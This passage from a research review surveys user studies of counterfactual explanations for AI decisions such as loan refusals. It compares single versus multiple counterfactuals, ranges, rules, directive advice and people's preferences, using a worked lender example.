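- The last saw the same grid with features to help them compare the cards. Each card showed the old value crossed out beside the new one and rated how feasible the change was. Buttons let participants reduce the grid to its most varied cards, or to cards that changed the same kind of thing.

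Participants then agreed or disagreed with statements about the explanation, or answered that they didn't know. One statement was that the model would have predicted good solvency if the loan had been ten months shorter. To compare the three groups fairly, Bove used seven questions based on a counterfactual that everyone had seen.

People who saw one card averaged 4.16 correct answers out of 7. Those with the plain grid averaged 5.14 and those with the comparison features averaged 5.0, both significantly more than the one-card group. The comparison features made no difference to understanding. On a longer test of 14 questions, the group with these features averaged 9.66 and the group with the plain grid averaged 9.78.

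Satisfaction was low in all three groups. On a scale from 1 to 6, it averaged 2.1 with one card, 2.5 with the plain grid and 2.9 with the comparison features. Bove, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, write in their summary of the experiment that several examples improved both understanding and satisfaction. However, only the group with the comparison features was significantly more satisfied than the group with one card. This improvement can't be attributed to the comparison features themselves, because the two groups with 23 cards did not differ significantly.

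Participants also explained in their own words which examples they would use to account for the refusal. The advantage of the longer list is less clear in these answers. In each group, 12 or 13 people showed that they understood that the suggested changes would have led to a different prediction. But 21 people with one card added theories of their own, for instance that Swann should open a savings account or find a stable job, compared with 15 with the plain grid and 11 with the comparison features. Eleven people with one card felt that they had received no explanation, compared with two in each of the other groups. This is consistent with White and d'Avila Garcez's argument that a single counterfactual explains little.

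The long list also led eight people with the plain grid and seven with the comparison features to think that changes from different cards belonged together, a mistake that is impossible with a single counterfactual. One of them concluded that the best changes were to borrow less, find a new job and wait ten years, which came from three separate cards.

If the lender's applicant made this mistake, she would read "an income of 42, or 4.5 years in your job, or no debt" as three requirements. She would aim for a score of 42 + 18 − 0 = 60 when 40 is enough, and might give up because that looked impossible. Under her lender's formula, making all three changes would do no harm. But Bove's model was a large collection of decision trees, in which changes that each work alone may fail when combined. Adding a sentence like "any one of these would be enough" above the list might prevent the mistake,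 but Bove did not test this.

### More detail in a single explanation

An explanation can also grow by describing more changes within one option. Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, in *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations* (2024), asked 280 people to rate explanations of a model that assessed credit risk. They compared three types:

- A plain explanation lists the features that mattered most, in the form "Because of X, the prediction is P."
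- A counterfactual names a change that would have led to a different prediction.
- A "complex counterfactual" adds an "even if" clause about a change that would not have altered the prediction. The lender's equivalent would be to add, "Even with an income of 36, we would have refused you."

Each participant rated eight explanations of one type, with one to three features each. Liedeker and colleagues report a "sweet spot" at medium complexity. Participants rated explanations of low to medium complexity as understandable in about 75% of answers, compared with less than 70% for the simplest and the most complex. When the researchers grouped explanations only by the number of features, participants found those with two the most understandable. More features also made explanations seem more complete. Participants considered about 35% of explanations with one feature detailed enough, 50% of those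 with two and 60% of those with three.

In the combined results, explanations with two features were rated the most understandable, but this comes from averaging different patterns. The ratings of ordinary counterfactuals hardly depended on how many features they mentioned, while plain explanations became more understandable with each added feature and complex counterfactuals became less understandable. The results therefore don't show that a counterfactual should mention two features, or that a list should contain two options.

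The study also did not vary the number of alternatives. "An income of 36 with a debt of 2" mentions two features but gives only one way to get approved, whereas "an income of 42, or no debt" gives two. Participants rated how understandable an explanation was, but were not tested on what they had understood. The retirement experiment by Shymanski and colleagues showed that such ratings are weak evidence of understanding.

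### Why the results differ

Eight counterfactuals worked badly for Tompkins and colleagues, but 23 worked well for Bove. The number alone cannot explain this difference, and their experiments also differed in several other ways.

| | Tompkins and colleagues | Bove |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions explained to each participant | 8 | 1 |
| Counterfactuals in the longest condition | 8 per decision, 64 in total | 23 |
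| Layout | A table with a column for each counterfactual | A card for each counterfactual |
| Help with comparing them | None | For one of the three groups |
| What the test was about | New applicants | The decision already explained |
| Explanations available during the test | No | Yes |

Tompkins and colleagues gave people much more to read. Their table had a row for each of the 23 features, with a hyphen wherever a counterfactual left the value unchanged, so readers had to search the columns for the few values that changed. Some row labels, such as "External Risk Estimate", would mean little to most people. Bove's cards showed only the features that changed, grouped under headings such as "Banking information", and used the same words as the application form.

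The counterfactuals that Tompkins and colleagues used were probably harder to read as well. Bove's never changed more than two features, whereas the later options in Russell's own FICO lists could change many more. If the longer lists in the Tompkins study had the same problem, participants had to read more options and more complicated ones. Applicants who receive eight short, distinct options from a lender may therefore not do as badly as the group with eight did.

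Help with comparing the options does not seem to explain the difference, since Bove's participants understood just as much without it. The sliders that Kölmel and colleagues tested in 2026 did not improve understanding either. Such help may still have had a practical benefit in Bove's experiment, where ten people with the comparison features picked out the most feasible examples, compared with four who had the plain grid. However, the cards shown with the comparison features included feasibility ratings, so those ten people may simply have read the answer.

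The most important difference is probably what the researchers measured. Bove tested whether people could interpret an explanation of one decision while they were looking at it. Seeing many cards may have made it clearer that each was a hypothetical alternative, which would help people answer questions about it. Tompkins and colleagues tested whether people had learned enough about the model to apply it to strangers from memory. That task is harder, and each extra counterfactual adds something to remember, so showing several could easily hinder it while helping with Bove's.

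The results of Tompkins and colleagues also depended on how understanding was measured. After seeing the counterfactuals, each participant took two tests of how well they understood the model. The number of counterfactuals strongly affected which features they picked in one test but had no significant effect on their predictions in the other.

This explanation fits both experiments, but nobody has tested it. A simple test would be to put the eight counterfactuals on cards, or to ask people who had seen Swann's 23 cards to predict the decision for somebody else. Nobody seems to have replicated either experiment, and recent studies have mostly varied something other than the number of options. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), for example, participants rated counterfactuals one at a time, each beside the original case. *Improving understanding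 and trust in AI* (2026) compared point counterfactuals with ranges, and found that the point counterfactuals did not significantly improve understanding over no explanation. Even the benefit of the first counterfactual, which was clear in the experiment by Tompkins and colleagues, may therefore depend on the task.

### Understanding a model and finding a way to approval

Neither experiment asked people to find a way to get approved that suited their own circumstances. Tompkins and colleagues had participants act as intermediaries, and Bove had them read about Swann. Tompkins and colleagues accept that diverse counterfactuals may still be useful for this, because every option in a small or uniform set might be infeasible. So their results don't give lenders a reason to stop sending alternatives to applicants whose circumstances they don't know.

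The experiments by Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing this. Participants planned courses for students who had been rejected for internships. Each student had star ratings in four skills, and each course raised one rating by one star. Participants could choose up to four courses over three semesters and had to get the student accepted as soon as possible. The model had no information about the timetable or how urgently the student needed the job.

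In one experiment, 100 participants tried to get a student accepted, using a single counterfactual on some tasks and a ranked list of the most important skills on others. They succeeded 78.5% of the time with the counterfactual and 77.2% with the list, which was not a significant difference. In a later experiment, 102 other participants did the same with two counterfactuals instead of one. They succeeded 88.1% of the time with the counterfactuals and 72.3% with the list.

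The counterfactuals' advantage over the list grew from about 1 percentage point with one counterfactual to 16 with two. This suggests that the second one helped, but Upadhyay and colleagues never compared one counterfactual directly with two. The two results come from separate experiments with different participants, and the later experiment included an extra type of timetable. The success rate with the list also fell by 5 points between the experiments, although the list had not changed.

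Following the first counterfactual exactly would always have been enough to succeed. One possible reason that a second still raised the success rate is that two examples reveal more about the model. Some participants compared them to work out which skills counted most. One put a single course into a subject because it might be important, then put the rest into the subjects that seemed to matter more across the two examples. These participants used the second counterfactual to understand the model, as advocates of diverse counterfactuals hoped people would, but they had only two examples and four features to consider.

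The timetables show more directly when an extra option is useful. On some tasks in the later experiment, one of the two recommended plans took two semesters and the other took three. Participants generally noticed and chose the faster plan. Their successful students needed 2.13 semesters on average, compared with 2.34 when participants used the list. In the earlier experiment, when the only recommended plan took three semesters, the average was 2.90.

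On other tasks, both recommended plans took three semesters, although a different combination of courses would have taken only two. Participants with two counterfactuals averaged 2.95 semesters on these tasks, no better than those who had seen a single slow plan in the earlier experiment. With the list, they averaged 2.36. Some participants wrote that they had to accept the delay because neither plan they had been shown could be finished sooner.

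## Do ranges and rules work better than exact targets?

A lender can give limits, such as "an income of 36 to 44 and a debt of 2 or less", instead of a list. The strongest evidence that people understand limits better than exact figures is a survey that VanNostrand and colleagues ran in September 2023.

The researchers recruited 264 American adults online and analysed the answers of 252. Each participant played a loan applicant whom a bank's algorithm had turned down. The algorithm used the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the size of the loan and its length in days. The researchers picked twelve refused applications and computed a point counterfactual and a region counterfactual for each. For example, one point counterfactual gave an income of $854, and the matching region counterfactual gave a range from $412 to $1,013. Participants saw either points or ranges throughout, in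 one of three formats: a table, sentences or number lines.

Everyone answered twelve questions, four of each of three types. Suppose the lender's applicant, who has an income of 32, two years in her job and a debt of 5, had received either the point "an income of 40 with a debt of 1" or the range "an income of 36 to 44 with a debt of 0 to 2". The questions would then have looked like this:

- *Feature alteration:* Which change is most likely to get the application approved: raising the income to 38, cutting the debt to 4, or neither?
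- *Instance prediction:* How would the algorithm treat an applicant with an income of 37, two years in the job and a debt of 2? The four possible answers ran from "very likely to be rejected" to "very likely to be accepted".
- *Feature sensitivity:* You have now been approved with an income of 40 and a debt of 1.9. Which feature, if it changed by a small amount, is most likely to lead to a rejection?

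The last type is useful to someone who has reached a target and must keep her finances there until the lender decides, for instance by putting off large purchases. She needs to know which of her figures has the least room to change.

| Average score | Points | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 12 | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 25 | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Predictions marked "very likely", out of 4 | 1.31 | 2.17 |

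All three differences were large and significant, and ranges led to more correct answers on every type of question. People given ranges took no longer to answer and were more satisfied with the explanations.

The format made no significant difference to understanding, but participants with number lines took 6 minutes on average to answer the twelve questions, compared with just over 8 for those with sentences. Ranges made people more confident in their predictions when shown in a table or in sentences, but not when shown on number lines.

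### Checking limits and guessing by closeness

Participants also described how they had reached their answers. Of the 125 who saw points, 45 assumed that an application with figures near the target would probably pass. One of them wrote about deciding whether the figures were "close enough".

Being close to a target is a poor guide to whether the lender will approve someone. An applicant with two years in her job, an income of 36 and a debt of 3 is fairly near the target of 40 and 1, but she scores 36 + 8 − 6 = 38 and the lender refuses her. Another with the same tenure, an income of 52 and a debt of 5 is much further from the target, but she scores 52 + 8 − 10 = 50, which is more than enough for approval.

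Of the 127 people with ranges, 59 described checking whether each value fell inside its range, and 42 looking for the value with the least room before its limit. Some of them called this "wiggle room". Only 14 relied on closeness.

People who check ranges can wrongly assume that every application outside the limits will be rejected. Some are approved, such as one with an income of 42, two years in the job and a debt of 5. One participant planned to predict a rejection whenever any of the four values fell outside its limits.

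Neither form explained why the limits were set where they were, and 69 of the 252 participants were confused about this. Some of the suggested changes were a lower income or a larger loan, which struck participants as illogical. One participant found the explanation clear but added that "WHY those criteria are valid does not make sense". A few suspected the bank was predatory.

### How far the questions favoured ranges

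A single point doesn't determine whether any other application would pass, so even someone who understood it perfectly would have had to guess whether an income of 37 with a debt of 2 was enough. Guessing at random on all twelve questions would give about 4.3 correct answers, assuming that a prediction counted as correct if it was on the right side of the scale. People shown single points averaged only about one more correct answer than random guessing would give.

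The sensitivity questions favoured ranges most directly. To write them, the researchers took an application that matched the explanation and moved one value close to the end of the approved range, which only the people given ranges, not points, could see. A value past the end of the range also doesn't always lead to refusal. In the lender's version of the question, a debt of 1.9 is just inside the limit of 2, but with an income of 40 and two years in the job, the applicant could let her debt rise to 4 and still be approved with a score of 40.

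The survey therefore measured both how much information an explanation contained and how well people understood it. VanNostrand and colleagues expected ranges to do better because a range contains all the information in a point, and more. That result was not guaranteed, because extra information can also confuse people, as it may have done when Tompkins and colleagues showed eight counterfactuals per decision. In this survey, people used the extra information without needing more time. The questions were also reasonable, since a real applicant will seldom end up at exactly 40 and 1.

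But the survey probably exaggerates the advantage ranges would have with an ordinary lender. Most people assume that more income and less debt never hurt an application. On that assumption, "an income of 40 with a debt of 1" also covers an income of 42 with no debt, so the point works as a range with one open side. Participants could not safely reason this way, because some of the explanations contradicted common sense and the researchers had told everyone to set aside their expectations. If a model does behave as people expect, a lender might get much of the benefit of a range by writing "at least 40" and "at most 1". The survey did not test that wording or compare a range with a list of several points, the kind of explanation that had helped Bove's participants.

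VanNostrand and colleagues also report that people who felt they understood the explanations, or who made firmer predictions, answered more questions correctly. However, they appear to have pooled the two groups for this analysis. Since people with ranges scored higher on all three measures, some of the association may only reflect which explanation people saw. The result doesn't show that an applicant can tell whether she has understood her letter.

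### Ranges and house prices

A later experiment included a group without explanations and found a much smaller effect. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, 236 online participants estimated the prices of Dutch houses from ten features, such as living area and year of construction. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of four groups, which received no explanation, scores for the importance of each feature, point counterfactuals or ranges. The counterfactuals described how a house would have had to differ for an AI model to value it €50,000 lower. There were three parts:

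1. For 20 houses, participants saw the model's prediction with its explanation, then estimated the true price.
2. For another 20, they saw only the house. They estimated both the true price and what the model would predict, and received the answers and the explanation afterwards.
3. For 30 more, they chose whether to submit the model's estimate or their own. In half of these cases, the researchers hid three of the ten features.

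In the first part, people given ranges made significantly smaller errors than people given no explanation, with a difference of 0.16 on a standardised scale. For people given points, the difference was 0.12, which narrowly missed significance. The gap between ranges and points was therefore only about 0.04, and *Improving understanding and trust in AI* reports no significant differences between the types of explanation.

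The abstract makes a much bolder claim, that the results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations over other tested explanation types". To support this, the researchers needed to show that ranges beat points and importance scores directly. They showed only that ranges did significantly better than no explanation, while the other two did not. This is a weaker result, because one group can just reach significance and another just miss it when the two hardly differ. The abstract also describes a within-subjects design, in which each participant would have tried every type of explanation, but each participant saw only one.

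In the second part, the groups did not differ significantly on either estimate. After 20 explained predictions, people given ranges were no better than the other groups at estimating what the model would predict for a new house.

This casts doubt on what the first part measured. The researchers treat a smaller error as a sign of understanding, but participants could see the model's prediction while estimating, and in the third part their own estimates tended to be worse than the model's. Anyone who stayed closer to the model's figure would probably have made smaller errors without understanding the model any better. The advantage of ranges disappeared once the prediction was off the screen, as one would expect if people had been relying on it. The researchers did not test this possibility.

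In the third part, people given ranges chose the model's estimate significantly more often than people given no explanation, but the other two groups did not. For houses with hidden features, no explanation made a significant difference, and every group chose the model's estimate more than half the time.

Together, the two experiments show much the same pattern as the experiments on lists. Ranges clearly helped when people could answer by reading the explanation, but they did not help people predict what a model would do with a case that had no explanation.

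### Rules

A rule might carry over to new cases more easily, since it describes how the system decides. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) tested this with an imaginary system that advises people with diabetes on their insulin. Healthy participants imagined being patients. For each situation, such as a cold day after a short night's sleep, the system recommended a higher or lower dose than usual.

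The researchers wrote two kinds of explanation by hand. One was a rule that stated thresholds, for example that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose above 30. The other described two past cases, a situation similar to the present one that had received the same advice and a day at 31 degrees when a normal dose had been right. Only the 31-degree case works as a counterfactual, so the experiment did not compare a rule with two alternative ways to a different result.

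In the first experiment, 45 people in three groups studied 18 situations with rules, with examples or without explanations. They then predicted the system's advice in 30 new situations and named the factor they thought had decided it. People who had seen rules were significantly better at naming the factor than either of the other groups. People who had seen examples were no better at this than those without explanations. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved predictions of the advice.

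One reason may be that the system was easy to guess. Even without explanations, people named the right factor almost 70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Participants also said they found it hard to apply the explanations to new situations, and several wanted to know why a rule held, as some of the loan applicants did. Rules made people feel they understood the system better, but their self-rated understanding was unrelated to how well they did.

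The second experiment, with 45 other people, used a system that was wrong a third of the time. Participants learned this from feedback during practice, then decided on doses with the system's advice and its explanation in view. Both rules and examples made people follow the advice more often than people without explanations, including when it was wrong. Neither significantly increased the number of correct decisions, though with only about 15 people in each group, van der Waa and colleagues could have missed a modest improvement.

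### One target for several people

An explanation can also become more general by applying to more individuals. Dairy farmers suggested this to researchers developing a system to predict udder infections. When the system flagged five similar cows, the farmers thought one shared explanation would reveal more about the herd than five separate ones.

Warren, Guéret and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, tried giving several people the same counterfactual, using predictions of whether people earned more than $50,000. In their example, separate counterfactuals give Tom, Mary and Joe targets of 50, 62 and 45 hours of work a week to earn that much. A group counterfactual gives all three a target of 50. This makes the pattern easier to see, though Joe's target is now five hours higher than it needs to be. Each person still gets only one exact target,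 so the explanation is more general but doesn't offer more options.

In training, the 207 participants predicted the incomes of 40 people and saw the correct answer and a counterfactual after each prediction. They then predicted the incomes of 40 other people without help. A third saw separate targets during training, a third saw shared ones, and the rest saw shared ones with a hint that the person belonged to a group with similar characteristics. In the second phase, participants who had seen separate targets were right 81.6% of the time, compared with 83.9% for those who had seen shared targets alone and 83.2% for those who had also seen the hint.

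These differences were not significant. Warren and colleagues still report "modest but definite improvements" in understanding, because a further test for a steady rise from separate targets to shared targets to shared targets with a hint was significant. But average accuracy didn't rise steadily, since the group given shared targets with a hint did slightly worse than the group given shared targets alone. The researchers point out that people were right about 80% of the time from the start, which left little room to improve. All three groups improved between the two phases, but they had also seen 40 correct answers, and the study had no group without counterfactuals to show how much of the gain came from those answers alone.

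Shared targets may work better when similar cases appear together. Warren and colleagues showed the training cases in random order, so cases from the same group were often far apart. Participants tended to make more accurate predictions for groups whose cases happened to appear close together, most clearly when they had the hint. A farmer who looks at five sick cows at once might therefore benefit more than these participants did. A target that also suits similar applicants has no obvious advantage for a refused applicant who sees only her own letter.

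### From correct answers to better decisions

Participants in these studies answered questions about other people's loans, estimated prices and incomes, and chose doses for imaginary patients, so none of them obtained a better decision for themselves. A loan applicant who understands her refusal letter still has to find a change she can make, carry it out, and apply again before the lender changes its model.

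Supporters of ranges recommend them mainly on practical grounds. VanNostrand and colleagues developed FACET, the program that computed the explanations in their survey, because existing recommendations were "often difficult or impossible for users to realistically enact". A range ought to be easier to reach than one exact figure. But the researchers told participants to ignore their own preferences about which features to change, so the survey could not show whether anyone would have found a range easier to act on.

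Ranges also have the practical drawback that they often require a larger change than the nearest single point does. The lender's applicant, for example, had to aim for an income of 44 to 48 instead of 42. She might understand that range perfectly and still work months longer than necessary, which a test of understanding cannot detect.

Two of the studies count greater reliance on a system, or greater trust in it, as a benefit. It can be, since people who let the AI model price the houses generally did better than people who trusted themselves. But the researchers kept the model's accuracy constant, so they could not tell whether ranges would also have led people to follow a bad model. In the insulin experiment, people did follow bad advice. The loan survey found that ranges made participants trust the bank's decisions more, although both groups had seen the same decisions. Unlike the people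 pricing houses, a refused applicant cannot choose whether the model is used. If a clearer letter makes her trust a decision based on a mistaken record of her debt, she may be less likely to ask the lender to correct it.

Some researchers have measured what people achieve with an explanation, mostly in games. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer had players choose plants to feed a pack of aliens over twelve rounds. After every second round, players learned which choices would have produced a better result, and the size of the pack showed how well they were doing. They learned faster from counterfactuals that stayed as close as possible to their own choices than from ones chosen to be more plausible. This is a small reason for caution about ranges, which often have to lie further from the original choices. Suffian and colleagues also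 measured how well people did, in a later version of the game, but they compared two programs that both recommended exact numbers of leaves.

The course-planning experiments by Upadhyay and colleagues are closer to a real second application, because participants had to get a rejected student accepted as soon as possible. None of the groups received ranges, but one experiment compared a list of the skills that had counted most against a student with the same list plus each skill's relative importance. The added information resembles the rates in the lender's general rule, but it brought no significant improvement. A complete rule might have done better, since relative importance does not show how much improvement is enough.

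## How specific do people want the advice to be?

A refused applicant who is told she needs "an income of 42" still has to work out how to reach that target. The lender could also suggest an action that might get her there, such as asking her employer for more hours. It can be exact about the target, the action, both or neither.

The lender can check a target against its model, but it is harder to know whether an action will work, partly because of chance. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives the example of a student whose state of mind on the day affects a test result. The same target can also require different actions from different people. One person can increase her savings by selling possessions, as Budde and colleagues point out, while another can do it only by earning more. And a single action may change several features. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement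 Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) reports that advice given as real-world actions contained fewer steps than advice given feature by feature, yet changed more features.

### Telling people what to do

Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021), in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, call an explanation "directive" if it tells the recipient how to reach the target. They asked online workers to act as loan officers and rank three ways of explaining a decision to a customer. In one case, the bank refuses Julie because her debts are 52% of her income. All three explanations tell her that she needs to get this down to 33%, but they differ in what they add:

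- The non-directive explanation adds no action.
- The specific directive tells her that paying off her car loan would be enough.
- The generic directive tells her that reducing her total debt could be enough.

The researchers padded the non-directive explanations so that all three were about the same length. They analysed the rankings of 54 people, who each judged nine refusals and six approvals. For approvals, the explanations described what would have led to a refusal.

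| Share of first choices | Specific directive | Generic directive | Target only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| Approvals | 40% | 28% | 31% |
| All decisions | 49% | 26% | 25% |

These results show that most people wanted an action added to the target, usually a specific one. Every version included the target, so the results don't show whether people would accept a vague target.

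How specific people wanted the advice to be depended on the case. For Julie, 38 of the 54 participants ranked the specific directive first and only 7 the generic one. For Evan, who earned $30,000 and needed more than $42,000, participants split almost evenly, with 20 choosing the specific directive, 15 the generic one and 19 the target alone. Evan's specific directive, which suggested a promotion, a second job or a new job, was also the option most often ranked last. Several participants found it condescending, and one objected that Evan "may not be able to increase his income". Singh and colleagues took such suggestions from financial advice websites. They think people may be comfortable reading them there but dislike hearing them from a lender that has just turned someone down.

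In another case, the generic directive got 29 votes and the specific one got 18. The customer, Kajol, had too many recent enquiries on her credit report, and the specific directive was to avoid applying for new loans for six months. This advice may have seemed unhelpful to someone who wanted a loan now.

Participants also differed from one another. One chose the specific directive in 13 of the 15 cases, and another in only 1. People who liked generic directives said these left the customer free to "get creative", while others found them too broad to be useful. Some participants tried to judge what the customer could afford and asked for details the profile did not contain.

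The study did not separate how specific an action was from how many actions a directive listed. Evan's "specific" directive listed three actions, and one participant preferred a generic directive because it offered two options and the specific one offered only one. The popularity of specific directives is therefore not evidence that people prefer one option to several. Participants were also all choosing advice for somebody else, so none of them had to act on it.

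### What an added action contributes

A later questionnaire helps to show what people get from a directive. Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, define an explanation as actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision. Their questionnaire asks recipients how far they agree that the information

1. is clear and easy to understand,
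2. helps them understand the reasons for the decision,
3. is relevant to their personal circumstances,
4. is socially appropriate,
5. lets them identify and correct misunderstandings about their situation,
6. lets them identify at least one feasible action,
7. lets them break an action down into explicit steps.

The researchers included the fourth item partly because of the complaints about condescension. They tested the questionnaire on directives, counterfactuals without actions, and descriptions of a typical case. One group of participants saw two explanations at a time and picked the more "actionable", a word the researchers deliberately left undefined. These participants favoured directives over counterfactuals, and counterfactuals over typical cases. A different group rated explanations with the questionnaire.

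The 42 people who rated loan decisions scored directives significantly higher than counterfactuals on only two items, the reasons for the decision and the explicit steps. The difference was not significant for finding a feasible action. One participant assumed that the average person would know how to improve a credit score. In a second setting, where participants played supervisors of employees who seemed likely to resign, directives did better only on explicit steps.

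The study had about 40 people in each setting, so it could have missed modest differences. Still, it suggests that many people can think of an action themselves once they know the target, and that a directive mainly saves them from planning it.

The questionnaire could also help compare broad explanations with narrow ones. A list of alternatives should score well on the sixth item, because only one of them has to be feasible, and a detailed plan should score well on the seventh. The researchers did not test this, since they generated just one counterfactual per case. They also stress that the questionnaire measures *perceived* actionability, so someone may rate a plan highly and then fail to carry it out.

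### Practical steps from a chatbot

A lender or a doctor could have a chatbot supply the steps. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) describes one built for people at risk of heart disease. A neural network predicts a patient's risk from health records, and DiCE, a program that generates varied counterfactuals, finds changes to things the patient can influence that would lower the predicted risk. A language model then turns these changes into recommendations, with reasons. The researchers also advise checking whether each recommendation is practical for the patient, and using rules to block absurd advice, such as telling an overweight young person to exercise less. A user who finds a suggestion impractical can say so and get another.

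The researchers tested the chatbot on 34 people who acted as patients. Of these, 28 correctly identified the main reason for a patient's predicted risk, 32 found a way to reduce it, and 30 worked out the effect of a particular change. Each task took two or three minutes on average. Participants liked that the chatbot broke its recommendations into steps, and one who had asked how to improve a patient's walking then asked for more detail about each suggestion. Another was glad to be able to ask any number of questions "without the bot judging me". These reactions contrast with the loan officers' worries about Evan, possibly because these users had asked for the advice.

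The 20 participants with more experience of chatbots scored about 19% higher on the tasks than the 14 novices, who had little or none. The difference was significant. The experienced users also asked more follow-up questions, and 65% of them checked the chatbot's recommendations against the charts beside the chat, compared with 29% of the novices. Novices often just thanked the chatbot or agreed with it. Bhattacharya and colleagues suspect that novices relied on it too much, but did not measure this, and the researchers found no invented or harmful answers in the conversations. One experienced user was warier because of "ChatGPT mishaps with medical advice". Only 4 of the 34 participants used the suggested opening questions, which the researchers had added because early testers struggled to start a conversation.

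No group received the same counterfactuals without the chatbot, so it is unclear whether the added steps caused the high success rates. The tasks also involved finding advice rather than following it.

### How much detail people prefer

A study led from the University of Antwerp looked at a different kind of specificity, the detail with which an explanation describes the features behind a decision. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, showed people pairs of explanations and asked which one a fictional customer would prefer. The explanations varied in three ways:

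- *Format:* a counterfactual, a ranking of the features that had favoured the decision, or a ranking that also included features that had counted against it.
- *Complexity:* three features or six.
- *Specificity:* detailed features or broad categories. For an online advertisement, this meant naming individual websites that the customer had visited or giving only their subject, such as fashion.

In the larger of two experiments, 960 Americans judged explanations of loan decisions. Each person saw either approvals or refusals, for either a laptop loan or a mortgage. The researchers estimated how much each property added to an explanation's appeal. Putting their averages into their formula gives the chance that a typical respondent would choose one explanation over another that differs in a single property:

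| Chance of choosing | Laptop loan approved | Mortgage approved | Laptop loan refused | Mortgage refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking over counterfactual | 86% | 83% | 57% | 49% |
| Detailed features over broad categories | 73% | 72% | 73% | 79% |
| Six features over three | 68% | 67% | 52% | 64% |

Counterfactuals were unpopular after an approval, but about as popular as rankings after a refusal. Ramon and colleagues had predicted such a difference, because psychologists have found that people prefer to think about what makes something happen rather than what would prevent it. An approved customer's counterfactual describes how she could have lost the loan, whereas a refused customer's describes how she could have got it. But the formats also differed in other ways. For example, counterfactuals can involve double negatives, and they lack the rankings' numerical weights and visual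 form.

Respondents preferred detailed features for every kind of loan decision. They also preferred six features to three, except after a refused laptop loan, when the difference was not significant. In the smaller experiment, with 216 people, respondents preferred less detailed features for online advertisements. The researchers suggest that someone who has already applied for a loan is thinking in concrete terms, unlike someone who is only browsing. They acknowledge that the two situations differ in many other ways.

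Thinking style also mattered. Respondents took a short test of puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not 10. After a refused laptop loan, the same calculation gives an 83% chance of choosing detailed features for someone one standard deviation above the average score and 59% for someone one standard deviation below it, so even less reflective people leaned towards detail. The test partly measures skill with numbers, which might account for some of the difference.

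These results are evidence against the idea that ordinary customers want explanations to be as short and general as possible. They do not show whether people would prefer "an income of 42" or "a higher income", because a detailed feature is not the same as an exact target or a definite action.

### Does the closest option appeal most?

Most programs choose options without asking people what they prefer. They look for the closest counterfactual or a sparse one, which changes few features. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether people would choose the same options.

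In a pilot, 20 online workers imagined that a lender had refused them and chose between two ways to get approval in each of 20 cases. They picked the closer option 64% of the time and the one that changed fewer features 69% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The 64% does not apply to choices in general, because the researchers had selected pairs in which the closer option was harder by their own estimates of how difficult each feature is to change. Those estimates predicted choices worse than chance, because participants disagreed with them and with one another. One participant said they would rather move from a private employer to a government job than borrow less.

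The main study involved 41 people, each interviewed on two days. On the first day, they made 25 choices, from which the researchers estimated how hard each person found it to change each feature. On the second, they made 15 new choices between the option that was closest by the standard measure and one that was easier for them according to those estimates. They chose the easier option 80% of the time. Earlier work on personal difficulty, such as that of Yadav and colleagues, had relied on simulated people. This study is evidence that estimates of personal difficulty can predict what real people say they would do.

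People also had limits. The interviewers made options gradually more demanding until participants rejected them. One participant said an income rise of more than 20% would mean changing jobs. Choudhury and colleagues propose that people first discard any option that exceeds one of their limits, then choose the easiest of the rest. With a limit of 20%, the lender's applicant could raise her income from 32 to at most 38.4. She would discard "an income of 42" but could still consider an income of 36 with a debt of 2. This model predicted 27 of the 32 choices in which both options were acceptable. But the researchers had designed it using the same interviews, so the 80% result is more convincing.

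Participants chose exact amounts, such as $5,257.29 a month, and rounded ones, such as $5,500, almost equally often. They cared about how hard the change would be, and one preferred "better numbers rather than nicer looking numbers".

Other studies give even less support to the standard measures. An experiment by Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), cited by Choudhury and colleagues, found that people's willingness to accept an option was unrelated to its closeness or sparsity. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, 167 people rated 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Across all 85, the correlations of closeness and sparsity with the average rating were both weaker than 0.1. The correlations were mostly negative for mushrooms, mostly positive for obesity and close to zero for heart disease.

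The researchers conclude that people wanted fewer and smaller changes in the mushroom explanations and fuller explanations for obesity. But on their scale, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 "definitely no", so unless they reversed the scores before calculating the correlations, people's preferences were the opposite. Either way, a measure that worked for one topic failed for another, and combining several measures helped little. The ratings reflect how good people thought an explanation was rather than whether they would act on it, since nobody can make a poisonous mushroom edible by changing its smell.

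### When a general statement is enough

These studies suggest that advice should state the target exactly, while the level of detail about the action should depend on the recipient. An applicant might be able to repay a debt of 5 from savings, by selling her car, or with a loan from her sister. A letter that tells her to sell the car is of little use to her. "Repay 5, in whatever way suits you" covers all three options, including the sister's loan, which the lender doesn't know about. General advice about the action also suits her if she doubts that the lender understands her life, or if the change concerns something personal, such as her job. Naming a specific action can make her suspect that the lender is steering her towards what suits the lender.

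Advice that gives only a target does not suit someone who doesn't know how to reach it. Telling a customer to improve her credit rating from F to C is of little use if she doesn't know what the rating depends on. For a customer in this position, 30 of the 54 loan officers preferred the specific directive to set up automatic card payments and wait six months. The best wording may be a target with two or three actions as examples. A lender that has asked about her constraints can leave out the actions she has already ruled out.

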